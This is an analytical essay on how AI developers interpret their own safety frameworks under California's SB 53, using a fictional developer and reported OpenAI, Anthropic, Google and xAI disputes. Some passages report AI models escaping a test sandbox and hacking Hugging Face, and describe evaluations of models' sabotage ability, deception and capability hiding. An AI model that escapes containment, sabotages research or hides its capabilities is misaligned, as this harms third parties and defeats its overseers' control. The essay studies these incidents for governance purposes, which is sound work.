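| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
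| Unredacted copy | Five years' retention | Nobody automatically | Whatever the developer removed from a published document, for example to protect trade secrets |
| Response to an employee's report | Monthly updates while the company investigates | The employee, with at least quarterly sharing with officers and directors | The status of the investigation and what the company has done |

The first two documents describe risks and what the company did about them, so Larkfield could summarize every test of its model without mentioning what it thought "deployment" meant. The retention rule doesn't help either, because it preserves only text that the developer removed from a published document.

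The employee process is more promising. Staff who work on certain serious risks can report anonymously, inside the company, that they believe it has violated SB 53. If one of them had complained the day after Larkfield's preview began, the company would have had to tell the employee within about a month what it was doing about the complaint. It would probably also have explained why it thought the release was allowed. That explanation would still have been late, but months earlier than the subpoena. But SB 53 requires only an update, so "We investigated and took no action" might be enough.

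SB 53 does require something close to an advance reading of one ambiguous phrase, "substantially modified." A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, and its framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require one. The legislature could have asked developers to explain "deployment" in the same way.

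The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to imposing a real duty to keep records. It would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The March 2026 amendments dropped that duty, though records of tests would not have shown how Larkfield interpreted a word in its framework anyway. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to require more through its rules.

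In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. Like the audits that California dropped from its bill, these would probably leave a record of how developers read their frameworks. But an annual audit could easily take place after the March release, and would then record only how the developer read its framework after that release. It would be better evidence of how the developer read the same wording at the next release.

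The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, requires more reasoning. Before putting one of the most capable models on the European market, a developer that has signed the code sends regulators a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, identify conditions that would undermine that justification, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. A developer could explain its reading of its own framework there, but the required content is mainly about risk.

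### What developers promise to document

A developer can promise better records in its own framework, and SB 53 then requires it to keep the promise. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is OpenAI's framework for SB 53 and also summarizes how OpenAI meets the EU code. In it, OpenAI promises to "document a justification" for why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts inform that justification.

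This promise would produce a useful record of some disputed judgments. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," not a test score alone. If the Attorney General questioned that judgment, a justification written before release could show what evidence the company considered and why it found the risk acceptable. OpenAI also promises to include its assessment results in a Model Report, which also serves as its SB 53 transparency report. For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether to update that report.

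The justification explains why a risk is acceptable, but a dispute may be about whether the framework applies at all. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally." If staff decide that an internal use is not one of those cases, the process does not start and nobody has to write a justification. Dominion's screening at Millstone had the same effect, because Dominion concluded from it that no full evaluation was necessary. The readings that matter most to a developer may be those that place a decision outside the framework, and those are also the least likely to leave a record.

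Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to the framework's text, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a board committee, and OpenAI publishes a changelog explaining them within 30 days. Like SB 53's own change rule, these rules might not cover a new reading of unchanged text. That could matter for OpenAI, whose critics have already challenged how it read an earlier framework.

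Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate, so the record has the approval of people with authority. But this process starts only if the company thinks the model has reached such a level, and because a safety case is an argument about risk, it may not show how the company interprets the framework.

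Anthropic has said more about who interprets its framework. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret and apply it. A dated ruling from that officer would have the authority that a staff member's chat message lacks. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, added regular public Risk Reports, which, like OpenAI's justification, are mostly about risk. They explain how the company's safeguards address dangerous capabilities.

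Any of these companies could close the gap with little effort by keeping a log of interpretations. Whenever staff relied on a disputed reading to conclude that the framework did not apply, or that a safeguard could wait, they would record the passage, the reading and the name of the person who approved it. The log would cover decisions that never reach the formal risk process. Companies may hesitate to start one because it would also give the Attorney General a list of their most debatable decisions.

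### When a lawyer wrote the memo

A developer has good reason to ask its lawyers what a passage in its framework means. If a Larkfield lawyer wrote the March memo in (a), the company could probably withhold it from the Attorney General under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer giving legal advice. If Larkfield did withhold it, the court would see no record and could not tell (a) from (b).

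If Larkfield used the memo to prove its good faith, it would give up privilege over the memo and perhaps over other legal advice on the same subject, because courts do not let a party reveal the advice that helps it and hide the rest. The Attorney General could then ask for that other advice, which might include an earlier draft that reached the opposite conclusion or an email in which another lawyer warned that a preview counts as deployment.

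Privilege can also hide (d). If the lawyer's memo had concluded that the March release *was* a deployment, Larkfield could withhold the memo, and again the court would see no record. California's Evidence Code forbids a judge or jury to infer anything from a claim of privilege. Larkfield's lawyers could still argue that "deployment" means general release, but they could not honestly tell the court that the company had understood the word that way in March.

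A second protection for lawyers' files covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation. Larkfield would be unwise to claim it for a memo that it also wanted to present as an ordinary business record, because the company would be arguing that the author wrote the memo with a dispute in mind. That is what counted against the railroad in *Palmer*.

California protects lawyers' advice more strongly than federal law does. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), a law firm had written Costco a letter advising whether some of its managers were entitled to overtime pay. Employees later sued over the same issue and sought the letter. The California Supreme Court held that the whole letter was privileged, including its factual parts, and that the trial court could not order someone to read it to separate the facts from the advice. California courts look at the main purpose of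 the relationship between lawyer and client, while federal courts in California look at the main purpose of the particular communication, so a memo that mixes legal advice with business planning is easier to obtain in federal court.

The two systems also differ over when a company that claims good faith loses the confidentiality of its legal advice. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a defendant who testified that he had believed his conduct was lawful would open his conversations with his lawyers to questioning, even if he never mentioned their advice. California requires more before a company loses confidentiality. In *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), a utility had to show regulators that it had acted reasonably in handling a gas contract that its lawyers had analyzed. The California Supreme Court let it keep the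 analysis confidential because it was not relying on the lawyers' advice to prove its case.

The Attorney General would probably sue Larkfield in a California court, which would apply California's rule. Federal courts also generally apply state privilege law to claims under state law. Larkfield might therefore be able to claim that it believed its June statement without revealing what its lawyers thought, as long as its evidence of that belief did not come from them.

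The simplest source would be a note from the executive who approved the release, recording what the company has decided the passage means and why. The lawyer's confidential advice can go in a separate document. If the executive writes the note for the staff carrying out the release, it is an ordinary business document, and sending the lawyer a copy does not make it privileged. She should leave out the lawyer's advice, because quoting it could put the privilege at risk. The note would show that Larkfield adopted the reading before it acted, but not whether a lawyer had warned against it.

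## Developers' disputed readings of their own frameworks, 2025 and 2026

Larkfield is fictional, but OpenAI faced a similar accusation in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. A watchdog group said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI answered that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Unlike Larkfield, OpenAI had already published its reading on the day it released the model.

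### The note in the system card

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. Some of the safeguards for models with High hacking ability concern misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that these safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. They apply when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale in-house.

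On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three of the tests that OpenAI used as warning signs.

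That rating seemed to trigger the misalignment safeguards. In a note deep in the card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability needed these safeguards. OpenAI's "intended meaning" was that a model needed them only if it had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. OpenAI promised to make the point more explicit in future versions of the framework.

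The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. By February 10, when Nolan reported the dispute, OpenAI had replied that it was confident it had complied and that the group's interpretation was wrong. A spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The documents did not look ambiguous to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release." *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that presents the Midas Project's side, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

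OpenAI stated its reading at the time of the public release, before the Midas Project's accusation but ten months after the framework. By then OpenAI knew which model the passage would affect and that the stricter meaning would require safeguards it did not have. Its statement is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thought in February 2026, but much weaker evidence of what the drafters meant in April 2025. A drafting note or an email from that spring would be more persuasive.

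The disputed safeguards also concern in-house use, which began before the release. By the day of the release, OpenAI had monitored its staff's sessions with GPT-5.3-Codex and gathered evidence about how the model behaved. If the decision that matters is the earlier one to let staff use the model, OpenAI's reading of its framework, first published on February 5, may have come too late. OpenAI could respond that it had no duty until it rated the model High, or it could produce an internal record made before staff began using the model. The word "recently" does not establish when the company noticed the problem.

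### The arguments on each side

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, because a model that can hack but loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to steal a copy of itself or secretly sabotage research for weeks. The company said that hacking ability removes one bottleneck to such attempts, but that they would also require autonomy.

OpenAI itself also drew attention to the problem, which a company hiding a breach would not usually do. It had rated the model High only as a precaution. If a cautious rating automatically triggers every safeguard, developers have a reason to rate their models less cautiously.

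The critics base their argument on the text. OpenAI could have written that the safeguards depend on autonomy, and it concedes in its own note that readers could take the passage differently. An unstated intention would count for little under the contract rules described earlier, and any remaining doubt would count against OpenAI because it wrote the passage.

The critics can also accept OpenAI's reading and dispute how the company applied it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as the public benchmark TerminalBench. But some of its own results pointed toward long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency." The federal government's Center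 for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

Other tests were more favorable to OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehavior. But it scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for the predecessor. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made that kind of argument about autonomy, although Apollo's tasks were too short to test autonomy directly.

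OpenAI applied different standards of proof to two capabilities in the same document. It treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. Under the first standard, OpenAI would have had trouble ruling out autonomy without a robust test, and its own reading of the framework would then have required the safeguards. This inconsistency is a more serious problem for OpenAI than the dispute over wording, because it remains even if the framework meant what the company said it did.

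OpenAI also could not easily claim that its safeguards were adequate. Its monitoring of internal use checked sessions only after they had taken place. The company acknowledged that this did not protect against harm well enough for the formal report it would write on internal deployment risks.

The critics have the better argument, based on OpenAI's own description of the wording. The note would still help OpenAI in court if its good faith mattered, because the company had publicly committed to this reading before anyone accused it.

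### Which document was binding in February

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but not every safety document it publishes. In February, Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding document. In July, Nolan (2026) described it as a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. By then OpenAI had a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, but it published that document on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), so that framework cannot have been the binding one in February.

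SB 53 already required OpenAI to have a published framework in February, and the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate. In its reported replies to the Midas Project, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not deny that SB 53 covered it. This suggests but doesn't prove that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53. If OpenAI had designated another document, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not by itself have violated SB 53's duty to comply, whatever the disputed passage meant.

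### Amending the text instead

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to the framework before the release and published its reasons.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required protections called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger, including security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law and about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic revised the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened a commitment just as it was about to apply.

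Anthropic's amendment was timed as conveniently as OpenAI's note, but it changed the standard only from then on. Readers could compare the old text with the new and judge the difference, without having to find out what Anthropic had privately believed the old words to mean. OpenAI claimed that its text had always had the narrower meaning. If that was correct, everything the company had done under that text since April 2025 also complied with it.

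An amendment can still be a bad decision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

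Karnofsky's account suggests that when amendments are too difficult, a company may instead look for a milder reading of a burdensome commitment, or for reasons to think its model falls below the threshold. Outsiders can detect an amendment much more easily than a biased judgment about a model's abilities. SB 53's requirement to disclose amendments therefore has some value, but only if companies cannot get the same result by reinterpreting the existing text.

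Anthropic also reduced its obligations under SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so a generous reading of it might damage Anthropic's reputation but would not by itself expose the company to a penalty for breaking its SB 53 framework.

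### Explanations from Google and xAI

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety testing. Google had promised public reporting on significant new models. When a journalist asked about the missing card, a Google executive said the company considered the release experimental, which closely resembles Larkfield's argument. The card appeared in April, about three weeks after the public started using the model.

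Google called the model "experimental" at launch, but it did not say until after the release that it thought an experimental release needed no card. Google might have recorded the same reasoning internally in March, in which case the reading would be contemporaneous even though the public learned of it late.

A second Google episode began on February 12, 2026, when the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

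A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had conducted further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project then suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start.

The two answers are compatible, but they are different defenses. The first implies that the framework required no new evaluations, while the second implies that Google did some anyway. The framework's wording gives the first little support, because a large improvement in performance would trigger the commitment whichever model produced it. The second would be a good defense if Google ran the evaluations before the release, which dated test results could show without any argument about wording.

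xAI offered its reading very soon after writing the text. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. Gallagher reports xAI's justification that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

The framework and the coding model came only a week apart, so xAI probably knew about the model when it wrote the framework and could have excluded such models in a few words. After such a short gap, xAI is more likely to have remembered what it meant, but the omission is also harder to excuse.

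### The Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The argument then turned to Critical, the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said in the framework that it would "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified strong enough safeguards and security controls.

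A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nolan quoted Calvin as saying that OpenAI's unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston thought the model would meet it on a plain reading, since the model had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several unknown flaws.

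Johnston also identified OpenAI's best textual defense, which is that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a model to find even the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. It was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face break-in were that serious. But this defense applies only to the first way of reaching the threshold. For the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new, that the target was not well defended, or that the model had received more than a general goal.

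OpenAI made none of these arguments in its reply. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Waiting for the facts was reasonable, but it also left the company free to choose a reading after learning which one it needed.

OpenAI was less free to change its reading on the older question of misalignment safeguards. In February it had said that these were necessary for models with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. The models involved in the break-in reportedly operated on their own for days. One of them was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Johnston responded, in substance, by asking where the safeguards were now. The reading that had excused OpenAI in February now seemed to require them, and the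 company could not easily abandon that reading after calling it the framework's intended meaning.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it had determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many research projects involving Astra until they could meet tougher security standards.

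These steps suggest that OpenAI took the threshold seriously once the company applied it. But Astra was not the unreleased model that had broken into Hugging Face, so the finding did not answer the question Calvin and Johnston had asked in July. A new framework would not answer it either, because OpenAI's obligations in July depended on the text then in force.

### Three releases without risk tiers

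The September dispute concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, so SB 53 undoubtedly applied. That framework describes risk tiers from 1 to 3 for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. OpenAI had made three releases since publishing the framework in May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards assigned a tier in any category, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

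The Midas Project counted at least three violations, which could carry penalties of up to $3 million. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and the newer document explained how that work aligned with legal requirements. OpenAI had published ratings under the Preparedness Framework for these models, including a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability.

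Each side can find support in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable," reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and documents the results of its assessments in the report SB 53 requires. A reader could reasonably expect that report to include the tiers, but the framework does not explicitly state that OpenAI will publish a tier for every model.

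For hacking, the missing tier may be only a matter of labels. Tier 2 has nearly the same definition as High in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and Tier 3 closely follows the Critical threshold as Nolan described it. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had disclosed the substance under another name.

The lack of a loss-of-control tier is harder for OpenAI to explain. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category, so a rating under the framework could not replace the missing tier. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. It also called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and warned that they might change substantially, but that is a poor reason to publish no result, especially after the events of July.

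Part of OpenAI's September reply repeated, almost word for word, a statement it made in May, before any of the three releases. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework that month, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. But OpenAI did not say in May that a rating under one document could replace a tier under the other. It implied that only after the Midas Project complained, so its reading on the disputed point is late. Under the DACA test for government agencies, the general statement from May would leave OpenAI some room to elaborate, though probably not enough to cover a category that the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

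The episodes differ in when the company first gave its explanation to the public:

| Episode | When the explanation first appeared | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Google, missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | After the release, in answer to a journalist | Late reading, though the "experimental" label dates from the launch |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security, May 2025 | About a week before the release | Amendment |
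| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Unclear, but no earlier than a week after the framework if xAI gave it with the release | Reading of uncertain date |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | On the day of the release | Contemporaneous for the release, possibly late for internal use |
| Google, Deep Think, February 2026 | After the release, in answer to the Midas Project | Late reading |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold, July 2026 | OpenAI gave none when asked | No reading |
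| OpenAI, risk tiers, September 2026 | In part with the framework in May, but on the disputed point only after the accusation | Late reading on the disputed point |

None of the late readings in the table is clearly a litigating position, because the companies were answering journalists and a watchdog, not a court or a subpoena. OpenAI's September reply comes closest, since California had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident the month before and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

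### California's lawsuit

At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The opening pages do not mention SB 53.

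Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total would depend on how the court counted violations.

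Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the case through California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. Plaintiffs often use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The court might then have to interpret OpenAI's framework. His main claims don't require that, because he can argue that OpenAI endangered the public or misled people about its safeguards without first proving which document was binding under SB 53 or what an ambiguous sentence in it required.

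In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The passage does not identify the policies. If they include the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may defend itself with a reading of it, but a private reading would be little help against the charge of deception, which depends mostly on what the public would have understood from OpenAI's statements.

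OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the reply as Boone reports it, Pusateri does not address the alleged breach of internal policies or say how OpenAI reads them.

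The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. That list includes no internal memos or approvals that would show how OpenAI's staff understood its policies before July.

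Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, not penalties, but the suit could still force developers to explain in court what their safety policies meant. Any reading a company offers there would be a litigating position unless the company can produce an earlier record of that reading.

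## How to detect a reading invented after the decision

A company with no earlier record can still have employees testify that they held the reading all along. In version (b), where Larkfield wrote nothing down, the executive who approved the March release might tell the court that she never thought of a preview for 200 customers as a deployment. If she first had that idea months later, while reading her lawyers' drafts, Larkfield is offering an invented reading, one that it claims to have held when it acted but did not.

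How honest a witness seems won't help a judge much in deciding whether she came up with her reading after the decision, because people can be confident and detailed about reasons they never had.

### Confident reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the rejected face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%). Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26%.

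Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blond woman. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. On average, explanations of switched choices scored the same as explanations of real ones.

Later studies found the same effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, but the share of switches that participants noticed varied widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% at once. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 107 of 264 switches, or 40.5%. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people noticed 18.9% at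 once but 60.9% at some point.

That last gap suggests that some people notice a switch and don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed each person the wrong picture eight times. Participants immediately reported 56.4% of the switches. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet, which brought the total identified to 92.1%. Participants' pupils also widened at the wrong pictures when they said nothing, a sign of surprise.

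Ten of the 41 never spoke up during the experiment. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. So people may be less blind to their own choices than the 2005 experiment suggested, but they still explained choices they hadn't made, often knowingly.

On one account, Larkfield's executive might honestly misremember her reasons; on the other, she might know better but go along with the company's story because everyone seems to expect it. A judge could not tell from her confidence which had happened.

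These experiments differ greatly from a product release. Participants chose between pictures within seconds and had little or nothing at stake, while an executive may spend weeks on a release and remember much of the process. The results show that ordinary people can fluently give false reasons for their choices, but they don't show how often executives do so.

### Why an accusation makes people defend what they did

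Larkfield's executive would also be explaining a decision she could no longer change, to people who might penalize her company for it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied how people think in a similar position. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others did so only afterward.

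The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and a person who recognized and connected several considerations scored higher. Among people who wrote after taking a position, those who expected to stay anonymous averaged 1.64, while those who expected to justify themselves averaged between 1.32 and 1.47. Taking a position made people's thinking simpler only when they also expected to defend it to someone.

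Having to justify themselves had the opposite effect on people who had not yet committed to a position. Those who wrote their thoughts first and did not know the other person's views averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for anonymous participants. They seemed to anticipate objections while they could still change their minds.

All the accountable participants in that experiment knew from the start that they would have to justify their views, but Larkfield's executive might learn this only after the release. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, varied when participants learned this. The participants read a stranger's answers to part of a personality test and predicted the rest. Those told before reading that they would have to justify their predictions predicted more accurately, and judged their own accuracy better, than those told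 only after reading.

A 1999 research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who learn after a decision that they must answer for it are likely to justify and excuse what they did, according to *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015). Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most of their mental effort then goes into "generating reasons why you're right and your critics are wrong."

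Hall and colleagues note that the evidence on accountability in general is more mixed, and much of it is favorable. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found many desirable effects on how people decide and behave. For Larkfield, the timing matters most. An executive who expects in March to have to defend her reading has a reason to test it, but by October, after the subpoena, she has a reason to find support for it.

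### Explanations that change

An enforcer should therefore rely less on how convincing the executive sounds and more on evidence that would differ depending on whether she held the reading at the time of the decision. If the company keeps changing its explanation, for example, it may have invented the reading afterward.

American courts have long experience with this in employment cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), a manufacturer had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor who had worked there for 40 years. The company said he had kept poor attendance records. Reeves offered evidence that his records were accurate and that the director responsible for his dismissal had made derogatory remarks about his age. A jury found age discrimination, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because it thought he had not proved that his age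 was the motive.

The Supreme Court unanimously reinstated the verdict. If jurors disbelieve an employer's explanation, they may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination, partly because the employer is in the best position to give the real reason. They don't have to draw that inference, and the Court recognized that in some cases the evidence could not support it.

*Reeves* concerned a false explanation. The next year, in *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2001), a federal appeals court treated an employer's changing explanations as evidence that its stated reason was a pretext.

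Suppose Larkfield tells a reporter in July that the model never crossed the framework's threshold for hacking ability, then argues in February that a limited preview is not deployment. The change is suspicious, because a company that had relied on the second reason in March would probably have mentioned it in July. But both statements could be true. The press officer may have talked to the engineers who ran the tests but not to the executive who approved the release. Lawyers also routinely offer several defenses in case the court rejects one.

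Explanations that contradict each other are much stronger evidence that one was invented. If Larkfield had told the reporter, "We treated the preview as a deployment and met every requirement," it could hardly claim later that it had understood "deployment" to exclude previews. Google's two answers about Deep Think were compatible, so the change between them is only weak evidence that Google invented either.

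The inference in *Reeves* would also prove less against Larkfield than it did against Reeves's employer. In a discrimination case, the hidden motive makes the firing illegal. A lie by Larkfield about its reasons would damage its claim of good faith, but the March release would still comply with the framework if the reading in the brief were correct.

### What the company did before anyone accused it

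Earlier releases can show whether a company followed the reading it now claims. In the earlier example, Larkfield made a dozen customers wait for the filter, which suggested that it counted limited access as deployment. But the filter may have been nearly finished anyway, or a different executive may have been more cautious than the framework required. The enforcer should look for the reason Larkfield gave those customers. The delay would be hard to reconcile with the brief if Larkfield told them its framework required it, but would prove almost nothing if Larkfield said it had found a bug.

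Work on the March release may be even more revealing. Suppose the project plan set the filter's deadline at March 9, the day before customers got access, and engineers worked through a weekend trying to meet it. People don't usually rush to satisfy a requirement they think won't apply until June. A request for an exemption would be stronger evidence still, because a developer who thought the requirement didn't apply yet would not need one.

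Even so, there may be an innocent explanation. An engineer who has never read the framework may set an early deadline just to leave time for testing. A cautious manager may ask for an exemption "in case we need one." The enforcer would have to find out whether the engineer or manager had any responsibility for interpreting the framework, and what answer they received.

Internal dissent can help either side. If a safety researcher wrote in March that the preview was obviously a deployment, her message shows that at least one informed employee read the word the way the Attorney General does. It also shows that somebody raised the question, so the executive's response matters. If the executive replied that previews did not count and explained why, the exchange is the kind of record Larkfield needs. If the executive replied that the customers had already signed contracts, that reason for the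 release had nothing to do with what the framework meant. If the executive never replied, Larkfield will have a harder time claiming that everyone thought the answer too obvious to write down.

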